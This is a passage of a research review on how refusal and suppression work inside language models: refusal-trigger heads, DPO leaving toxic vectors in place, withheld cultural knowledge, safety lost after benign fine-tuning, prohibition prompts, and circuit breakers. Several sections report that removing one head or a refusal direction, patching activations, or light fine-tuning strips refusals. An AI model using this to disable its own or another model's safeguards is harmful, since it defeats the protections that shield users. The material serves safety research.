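Frank often calls the trigger "the gate", which is accurate in that several later heads contribute less without it. But the name could mislead readers into thinking that refusal depends on this one head, and the Phi experiment provides no evidence of that.

An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* described the gate as "causally necessary" and reported the same arrangement in twelve models. The October 2026 revision calls the gate a trigger rather than a self-contained mechanism and limits the full analysis to three models. Both changes make the claims fit the evidence better.

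Frank only screened the other nine models, which have between 2 and 72 billion parameters, for heads with high patching scores, and didn't test whether later heads depended on these heads or whether removing them changed any text. Some of the candidates can't be triggers in the same sense. The candidate in Qwen2.5-72B is in the final layer, so it has no later heads to activate. The candidate in Llama 3.3 70B had slightly negative sufficiency, and a different screen gave a different head.

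In a separate test on Qwen, patching the most important feed-forward layers changed an internal harm signal two to four times as much as patching the attention head L17H17 did. Frank hasn't identified which features in those layers are responsible. The trigger is one point where detection influences refusal, but there are clearly other routes.

### The timing of the trigger

In Qwen, the trigger is in layer 17, halfway through the network, so it can use only what the model has computed by then. The amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23. To see when a refusal forms, Frank converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Refusal words first appeared at layer 24, for 7% of the political questions, and reached 17% around layers 34 and 35. This order is consistent with the trigger causing the refusal words but doesn't prove it.

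Frank also found that the trigger can miss content that only deeper layers appear to register, but does not settle whether those layers recover its meaning. Frank suggests testing whether a second detector deeper in the network would help.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, patched whole layers to measure when refusal arises in the network. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating example replies, by imitating replies with written reasoning, and by learning to prefer one reply to another. Patching had some effect from the first layer in almost every case, and the effect was largest in the late layers. They suggest that early layers recognise harm and later ones carry out the refusal. The late peak is weak evidence for this because the residual stream at a late layer already contains the results of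 all earlier layers.

The more useful finding is that the training method changes which components most affect refusal. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with written reasoning, a feed-forward layer had the largest effect, and after preference training the effect was spread over many components. A map of the heads behind refusal may therefore no longer be accurate once a developer retrains the model.

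A small comparison of Qwen generations suggests the same thing. Refusals of political questions rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, and the heads that Frank's screens identified also changed. Over the same period, an automated rating of how slanted the answers were rose from 2.6 to its maximum of 5, so an evaluation that counted only refusals might miss the remaining censorship.

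### Other safety-related heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found much stronger evidence for the importance of a single head. They removed each of the 1,024 heads in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and read the model's answers. Most removals made no difference, but removing one head made the model answer most of the harmful requests it would normally refuse.

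This doesn't contradict the Phi result, because models may depend on single heads to different degrees. The effect of removing a head also depends on the method. When Zhou and colleagues removed heads in another way, the answers hardly changed, and the two methods gave top-ten lists with little in common. A head that seems dispensable under one kind of ablation may matter under another, so Phi's 32 refusals out of 33 apply only to the intervention Frank used.

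Zhou and colleagues also replaced all the chat model's attention weights with those from before its chat training, and the model stayed almost as safe. They conclude that attention heads mainly extract safety-relevant information, and that models learn most of this from ordinary text. Chat training could then change how the rest of the network uses this information, which would also fit the differences Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found between training methods.

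Other heads may continue to signal harm when a model fails to refuse. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused when asked plainly but answered as part of a jailbreak. Some heads in the early layers contributed much less to refusal during the jailbreaks, but a group in the middle layers stayed active.

They used signals like these, which persist through a jailbreak, to build a detector that needs no training. Averaged over ten sets of prompts, the Llama 3 version scored 0.888 out of a perfect 1, about the same as the best dedicated safety classifier they tested (0.880). The Llama 2 version scored only 0.752. The analysis of individual heads used 176 successful jailbreaks for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2, and left out the feed-forward layers.

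*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small group of heads that inhibit refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These heads reduce the refusal signal near the end of the reasoning. Frank also found groups of heads with opposing effects, so a refusal may depend on the balance between heads that promote it and heads that inhibit it.

The study closest to Frank's is by Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*. They looked for detection heads, which shift their attention to a harmful word when it replaces a harmless one in the same sentence, and for refusal heads, whose output points towards refusal while the model writes its reply. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, and removing certain neurons between the two weakened the refusal heads even more. This supports the idea that detection comes first and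 refusal later, with feed-forward layers playing a large part in connecting them. It doesn't show that any detection head is one of Frank's triggers, because the two studies define their heads differently.

Chu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the mechanism by multiplying the output weights of the heads and neurons they had found, without further training. Across six models, the share of safe replies to one type of jailbreak rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average, and accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%. Those benchmarks don't test whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

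## Preference training against toxic text: what stays in the weights

Training can make a model less likely to produce abusive text without teaching it to refuse anything. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training and minimises this loss:

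$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the preferred and rejected texts, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities from the model and its frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the preferred text's probability and dividing the rejected text's probability by 100 lowers the loss to about 0.46.

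The loss depends only on these probabilities, so a model that can no longer write the rejected text can have the same loss as one that still can but avoids it.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, investigated which of these happens in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters. They treated each feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

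$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, not the sigmoid. The key vector $k_i$ determines how active neuron $i$ is, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". To check that the vectors affect the model's output, the researchers subtracted one from the residual stream. The average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

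Each of the 24,576 training pairs for DPO contained two GPT-2 continuations of a Wikipedia sentence, one generated normally and one steered towards toxic language. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. After "Holy", the model's top prediction for the next word changed from a swear word to "cow", but the swear word still ranked fourth.

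DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. All the model's parameters, including these vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the toxic neurons were less active, because DPO had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them.

Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons small negative activations, so moving a value vector in one direction shifts the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by −0.01 along some direction. Together they add $1{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.01) = 1$ to the residual stream along that direction, although no single vector has moved far.

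Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for moving too far from the original. They also returned the model's toxicity to its original level, which confirms that DPO had not removed the ability to produce toxic text.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that quietening toxic neurons alone does not produce most of DPO's effect, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quietening them. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, and selected the 256 neurons in each whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards toxicity. They then set these neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else.

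In GPT-2 Medium, this patch lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. (The scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity classifier.) The neurons' share of the reduction is therefore

$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} \approx 24\%$$

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | After patching 256 toxic neurons | Share of DPO's reduction |
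|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Under a narrower definition, which included only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, each model had 3 to 59 such neurons, and they accounted for 0.4% to 20% of the reduction. These percentages are approximate because patching in a neuron's average activation ignores how its activation varies from word to word.

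Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes in activation across the whole network. They sorted neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Training lowers activations in the two groups that point towards toxicity and raises them in the two that point away from it. For example, a neuron that points away from toxicity but has an activation of −0.10 contributes slightly to toxicity, and raising its activation to −0.08 reduces that contribution.

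Only 52% to 58% of neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity. The changes in the rest increased it, so the overall improvement is the difference between two large opposing effects.

Patching all four groups together produced between about 85% and 120% of DPO's reduction. A large reduction was to be expected, since the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell. A better test did not use the activations after DPO. The researchers changed the activations of about 55% of neurons by 1% each, according to the same rule, and toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models. The output matched real text somewhat less well. In Llama, a measure of word overlap with Wikipedia passages fell from 0.225 to 0.196.

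Lee and colleagues had already found that the changes to the weights were spread across many layers, so the result corrects the earlier account's emphasis on toxic neurons more than it overturns that account. The new finding is that these changes reduce toxicity mostly by means other than the toxic neurons. However, the analysis treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, and the division into four groups no longer made sense.

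### What follows if the material remains

Both groups found that the toxic value vectors survive DPO almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are only "thinly masked" and that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring them back. They didn't test this prediction directly.

The claims that material remains in the weights, that someone can recover it, and that it will resurface in normal use each need their own evidence. Comparing weights before and after training can show that material remains. Showing that someone can recover it takes a successful intervention, such as the one by Lee and colleagues. Showing that it resurfaces would require measuring how often an unmodified model produces it on ordinary prompts, which neither study did. The score of 0.208 comes from prompts selected to elicit toxic text, so it probably overstates the toxicity of everyday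 output.

Safety training sometimes suppresses useful knowledge along with toxic text, but the model can still keep that knowledge in its weights. Removing a region of the network might eliminate toxic vectors permanently, but it could also delete useful knowledge.

### Withheld cultural knowledge

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about public opinion in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared the models' answers with those of people in each country. Of the 864 questions, 29 were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

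When a model declined to answer, the researchers looked at the logits for the possible answers at the start of its reply and calculated the average answer they implied. They scored this average, $\hat y$, against the survey average, $y$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, a model average of 2.4 and a survey average of 3.0 give a score of 0.8.

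On the sensitive questions, the suppressed answers scored 0.718 on average, and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. The comparison may slightly favour the suppressed answers, since an average, unlike an actual answer, can fall between two options. But there was still a gap of 0.025 in a fairer test, which used averages on both sides and compared refusals with answers to the same question.

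Such a small gap is weak evidence that models suppress their better answers, though it is better evidence that a model can have an answer even when it refuses to give one. When models did reply, the option with the highest logit matched their written answer 92.5% of the time, so the logits are informative, but they are unreliable for individual questions. In one model, reversing the order of the answer labels changed the score by 0.147 on average, far more than the gap, although the changes went in both directions. The gap in average scores also disappeared in a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, where only comparisons of the full spread of answers still favoured the suppressed ones.

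The training history of OLMo 32B, an open model, supports the same conclusion. Between the first and last stages of its instruction training, the share of sensitive questions it refused rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while its score on the questions it did answer improved from 0.599 to 0.667.

Zahraei and colleagues classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases where models tended to withhold reasonably accurate answers. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately. Removing a gate wouldn't help with those nine, because the models don't have an accurate answer to release.

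### What the patching experiment shows

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether they could change Tulu 3 8B's refusals by changing its activations. They used questions that the model answered about one country but refused about another. Copying activations from the answered run into the refused run made the model answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying them in the opposite direction made it refuse in only 7 of 48.

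The 42 switches show that the refusals were easy to remove, but they don't show that the model then gave the right answer for the country it was asked about. The copied activations came from a question about a different country, and the test counted only whether the model answered.

The low number in the reverse direction is also ambiguous. If the copied layer contained a simple switch between answering and refusing, copying a refusal should have worked about as well as copying an answer. Instead, these refusals may be so fragile that almost any disturbance removes them. A separate experiment gives this some support. In a small test, removing the refusal direction at one layer of Tulu eliminated all the refusals, but removing random directions there eliminated 88% of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction worked no better than removing a random one. Copying activations from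 one refused question to another would help test this explanation, because it would disturb the model without supplying an answering state.

The 48 pairs come from only eight questions and one model. In only one case did Llama refuse a question about one country and answer the same question about another, so the researchers could not repeat the experiment on Llama.

The researchers had limited success finding a single feature behind the gate in Tulu, and even less in other models. One feature in Tulu was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, fewer than 0.4% of the moderately sensitive ones and none of the harmless ones. Removing it shifted the answer that the researchers read from a middle layer, but they didn't measure whether it changed any refusals. They also trained 30 separate autoencoders and found a similar feature in each, but removing it moved the answer in the expected direction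 in only 16. In OLMo and Llama, the best candidates barely distinguished sensitive questions from others, and removing them had no reliable effect.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training probably blocks answers and partly overwrites the information behind them, with blocking having the larger effect on sensitive questions. Their evidence for overwriting is that differences between countries become harder to read from the later layers. They didn't check whether this also happens in models without safety training.

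### Ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so a suppressor may have to survive training by people who aren't trying to remove it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how refusals change when Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and replies with no harmful content. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether each reply was unsafe. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, to LoRA, a widely used method that trains only a small set of added parameters and uses fewer computing resources.

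| Model | Unsafe replies before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, extra safety training | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

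The extra safety training on 10,000 examples eliminated unsafe replies on this test before fine-tuning, but it did little to preserve refusals afterwards.

The highest rates come from unusually destructive training. After 100 examples, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably notice and discard such a model. The LoRA results are more worrying in practice, because Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU when it gave unsafe replies to 44.8% of the harmful requests. Qwen also lost most of its refusals after 100 examples, while its accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a model can lose most of its refusals without severe general damage.

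Other recent work supports the general finding. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) finds that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave more unsafe replies after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

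### Why the refusals disappear

Examples in the new data that conflict with safety training make the loss of safety worse, but they aren't the main cause. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least, it still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

They propose instead that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognizing harm to refusing. To trace this route, they read logits from the residual stream at each layer, much as Frank did with Qwen, and compared refusal words with compliant ones. After fine-tuning, support for refusal still grew through the later layers, but support for compliance grew earlier and ended higher.

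Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11-fold after fine-tuning, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They see this as a sign that the route to refusal has become fragile. The increase could also result from the lost refusals, since the gradients used in this measure tend to be larger when the model assigns the target text a low probability.

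The patching result adds little. Restoring the final layer's state from the safe model recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusal, but we would expect a figure near 100% because that state almost completely determines the next word.

The strongest evidence that the ability to refuse survives ordinary fine-tuning is that a few safety examples can restore it. Ten brought unsafe replies back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe replies, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with extra safety training, without changing the weights. Safety training leaves harmful abilities largely in place, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to do the same to the ability to refuse. In both cases, modest training changes which response the model gives.

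Other researchers emphasize the original training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a proposed "elasticity" effect, in which models quickly return to their earlier behaviour because the original training data vastly outweigh the safety data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) treats this resistance to safety training as an alternative to the view that safety training is simply brittle. The results from Llama and Qwen fit either explanation.

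These experiments measured refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show how long DPO's effect on toxic language would last. They also cover only fairly small models, and Guo and colleagues tested mainly in English. They do show that suppressed behaviour can return in those models through training that nobody intended as an attack, but they provide less evidence about models that nobody retrains. Llama gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, but most people never make such requests, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

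## Instructions not to mention something

A user can suppress an output without changing the model's weights by writing an instruction such as "do not mention the price" in the prompt. Chat models often comply, but the instruction stops working once it is no longer in the model's input. It also puts the forbidden word in that input, which may make the word harder to avoid.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often these instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B. Each of 2,500 prompts had one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model had to answer in one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each restricted prompt and compared them with $P_0$, the probability that the free answer would begin with that word. A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the chance of a violation as

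$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

This test is harsh because it forbids the only correct answer and limits the response to one word. A model asked to describe Paris without the word "capital" can do so in many other ways.

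The instruction sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. This happened on 27% of the prompts where the model's preferred answer broke the rule, and on 13% of those where it didn't. More often, the instruction barely changed the word's probability or didn't lower it enough.

### The white bear effect

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought more persistent. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They combined 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, with 136 writing prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment". They tested five versions of each prompt, using probes at every layer to estimate whether the concept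 was present.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Probe score at layer 1 | Outputs that named the concept | Similarity of the output to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the concept | 0.76 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Don't mention the concept | 0.79 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Don't mention anything that fits a description of it | 0.66 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Don't mention something unrelated | not reported | 12.3% | 0.299 |

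The probe score rose by 0.63 when the prompt prohibited the concept. The effect size $d$ (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 2.11, above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

However, these scores average the activations at every token, including the words of the instruction. When the researchers used only tokens associated with the concept, the score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any attention head had acted, compared with 0.22 without an instruction. Much of the effect therefore shows only that the prompt contains the word. At the last token, just before the model starts writing, the effect was smaller ($d = 0.72$ at its peak in layer 3) and faded in deeper layers.

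The version with a description was meant to address this problem, since "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" doesn't name the bear. It raised probe scores by about 0.5 at the most affected layer in all three models ($d$ between 1.25 and 1.53). But the description contains closely related words, and in Mistral this effect also peaked at layer 0.

On average, the model paid slightly less attention to a forbidden concept than to one it had to include. Some heads did the opposite, most of all head 4 in layer 14, which gave the forbidden concept an extra 6.8% of its attention. The same head also stood out when the researchers compared the direct prohibition with an unrelated one, but that comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. With about a thousand heads, a few would probably stand out by chance.

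The evidence that the forbidden concept shaped the surrounding text is weak. Prohibiting the concept made outputs about 0.012 more similar to it than giving no instruction did ($d = 0.23$), a tenth of the effect of asking for it. An unrelated prohibition raised similarity even more, so part of the increase may come from adding any prohibition. When the forbidden concept was self-harm, the related text was often about crisis management and safety planning, which a developer might want.

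The zeros in the table are also misleading because Ramnauth and Scassellati removed outputs that named a forbidden concept before analysing the prohibited conditions. Only 375 of 408 outputs remain for the direct prohibition. If all 33 missing outputs broke the rule, the failure rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% with no instruction. The other conditions kept such outputs, which raises their similarity scores. The comparison with the unrelated prohibition is therefore less reliable, but the small increase over no instruction may be an underestimate.

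Even the probe results don't show the full human effect, in which suppressing a thought makes it more accessible than usual. Across most layers, asking for a concept produced higher scores than prohibiting it.

### Telling a model not to think about a word

A better test measures how strongly a model represents a concept while writing about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream on that sentence's tokens and a vector for the word, using vectors for other words as a baseline.

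In every model, the word was weaker after "don't think" than after "think", though in most models it stayed above the baseline. Changing "I often think about aquariums" to "I don't often think about aquariums" made much less difference, or none, so the negative wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation fell to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, the representation was still above the baseline at that layer.

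Lindsey's baseline uses words the prompt doesn't mention, so it can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of naming the word. Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), helps separate the two. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how much the current activations would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to produce them now or later. The researchers asked newer Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking about a concept or ignoring it, then checked whether the concept ever ranked first.

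With no instruction, the model almost never represented the concept. It did so more often when told to ignore the concept, but much less often than when told to think about it. Mentioning the concept could have almost as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. This suggests that models can weaken a representation on request, but that the request also strengthens it by mentioning the concept. "Don't think about X" worked less well than "ignore X".

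*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, adds that "damn" and "failure" often appeared in the readout when the forbidden concept did. Anthropic suggests that the model may be recognising its lapse, but the readout shows only that its activations favoured those words.

### Does a model need the concept in order to avoid it?

A model that obeys "don't mention knives" may have to represent knives to recognise which words to avoid. GPT-2 Small's copy-suppression head similarly lowers a word's logit only when earlier layers predict that word. If a model does need to represent a forbidden concept to avoid it, finding that concept in its activations is not evidence that suppression has failed. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest this interpretation, but say they can't settle it with correlational evidence.

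The Jacobian lens study provides some causal support, though from only one example task. The model needed a concept's vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it. Naming it depended on the vectors in later layers. Removing every trace of a forbidden concept could therefore make a model more likely to mention it.

Probes, cosine similarities and Jacobian lens readouts show that a concept is present. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether that information affects the answer. In Rana's experiment, Qwen's attention to the forbidden word was higher than its attention to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain the failures.

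Comparing outputs with and without an instruction shows that the instruction has an effect, but not which activations carry that effect. To find them, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts. Rana replaced the restricted prompt's residual stream at the position just before the answer with the free prompt's, one layer at a time.

Replacing it in any of the first 18 of Qwen's 28 layers changed almost nothing. Replacing it in the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average in cases where the instruction had worked. This is the expected effect of patching the final layer, so the result adds little.

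In the failures, replacing the residual stream around layer 24 lowered the forbidden word's probability by about 0.15 on average, so the instruction had made the model more likely to say the word. This average doesn't describe a typical failure, because the sample included unusually many failures on words with a low $P_0$, where the instruction backfires most often.

Rana also split the word's logit into contributions from different components. For words with a high $P_0$, the last feed-forward layer added 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Most of the difference between failures and successes in that layer therefore came from the feed-forward contribution.

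### Three methods in a game of Taboo

In the game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word by describing it without using certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian Taboo cards to compare instructing a model not to use the forbidden words with two other ways of suppressing them. The models tested were Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

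The first method instructed the model to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root. The second blocked words during generation and had two versions. The simpler version set the logits of matching tokens to minus infinity from the start, which can block far too many tokens. For example, one card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are also common function words, the software blocked 2,171 tokens. The other version let the model generate text without blocking any tokens in advance and checked each completed word. If the word was forbidden, the software returned to the start of that word, blocked its first token at that position and continued generating.

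The third method, used only on Gemma, was a form of activation steering. It pushed the residual stream away from sparse autoencoder features associated with the forbidden words, which the prompt didn't mention.

The table shows the share of descriptions that avoided the forbidden words, related forms and the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
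|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking after checking each word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Weakening the concepts internally | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words, but gpt-oss-20b often revealed the target word instead. Without reasoning, it did so in 17.5% of descriptions under either form of blocking, compared with 12.9% under no restriction. The prompts never told the models to avoid the target word, so adding that instruction might have prevented some of these failures.

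Weakening the concepts internally was much less reliable than the instruction. Even this result may overstate the method's reliability, because the method often made Gemma switch language, and a check for Italian words could miss a forbidden word in translation. In the sample that people read, 45% of the descriptions produced with this method contained or switched to another language, usually English, French or Spanish. The method also acted at only one layer, on the feature most active for each word, which may not be the feature that leads the model to say it.

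The descriptions also had to be guessable, so Candussio and colleagues asked people to guess the targets. People guessed correctly from 38% of descriptions written with blocking, 31% with weakened concepts and 23% under an instruction. The researchers suggest that blocking pushes models towards precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes them vague. Judging by the percentages, people saw only 29 descriptions for the weakened concepts and just over 60 for each of the others, so the order is uncertain. All three rates were far below the 85% for descriptions that people had written after some thought.

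Two language models also acted as judges, and in most comparisons they too identified the target more easily with blocking than with an instruction. But their accuracy was low, even when Gemma judged its own descriptions. In that case, the first token of the target was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses only 17% of the time with blocking and 11% with an instruction.

A good description in the game Taboo conveys an idea without using the obvious words for it. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a conversation would count such a description as a failure, so the method that works best in the game isn't necessarily the best safeguard.

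## Circuit breakers: training that disrupts internal states during harmful output

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) presents a method that aims to suppress harmful content rather than particular words, because a model can still express the same idea in other words. The method trains models so that their internal states change drastically on harmful text, which usually stops them from continuing it. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when there is a fault, not from the circuits of heads and features in interpretability research. The main version of the method is called representation rerouting.

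Refusal depends largely on the model's state just before it begins to reply. If the model starts to give a harmful answer anyway, it may have difficulty stopping. Rerouting applies to the state at every token, including those in the answer, so it can interrupt an answer that has already begun. The model then often produces meaningless text rather than a refusal.

Zou and colleagues argue that this makes the method independent of how a request is worded. Harmful requests can be worded in endless ways, but in their view the answers all pass through similar internal states. If so, training has to cover only the harmful outputs, not every prompt that could produce them.

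### The two losses

Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that has a small set of trainable weights added (LoRA). It uses two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by another language model. The second contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and, if the model already refuses harmful requests, examples of refusals.

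On a harmful text $x_s$, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' internal states, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

On an ordinary text $x_r$, the loss is the distance between the two states:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

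The first loss pushes the state on harmful text away from its original direction, and the second holds the state on ordinary text in place. Their weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3 8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weights therefore start at 10 for disruption and 0 for preservation, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each.

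Suppose that internal states have only two dimensions, and that the original state on a harmful sentence is $(3, 4)$. If the new model's state is $(4, 3)$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.96$$

If training moves the new state to $(4, -3)$, it is perpendicular to the original state and the loss is zero. Moving it further, to $(-3, -4)$, makes the cosine −1, but the loss stays at zero. Suppose the state on a harmless sentence has also drifted by a distance of 0.5. With the weights used halfway through training, the total loss is $7.5 \times 0.96 + 2.5 \times 0.5 = 8.45$ before the harmful state moves. It falls to 1.25 when that state becomes perpendicular, because only the drift term remains.

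The first loss depends on the angle, not the length, so a state of $(40, -30)$ would satisfy it equally well. It also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead.

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states towards random vectors. In Llama, some versions failed to train, and with the one that worked, the model still answered 9.7% of harmful requests on average across six tests, compared with 2.5% with rerouting. Mistral 7B answered fewer harmful requests with a random target than with rerouting (2.8% compared with 7.0%), but the random target did more damage to ordinary conversation.

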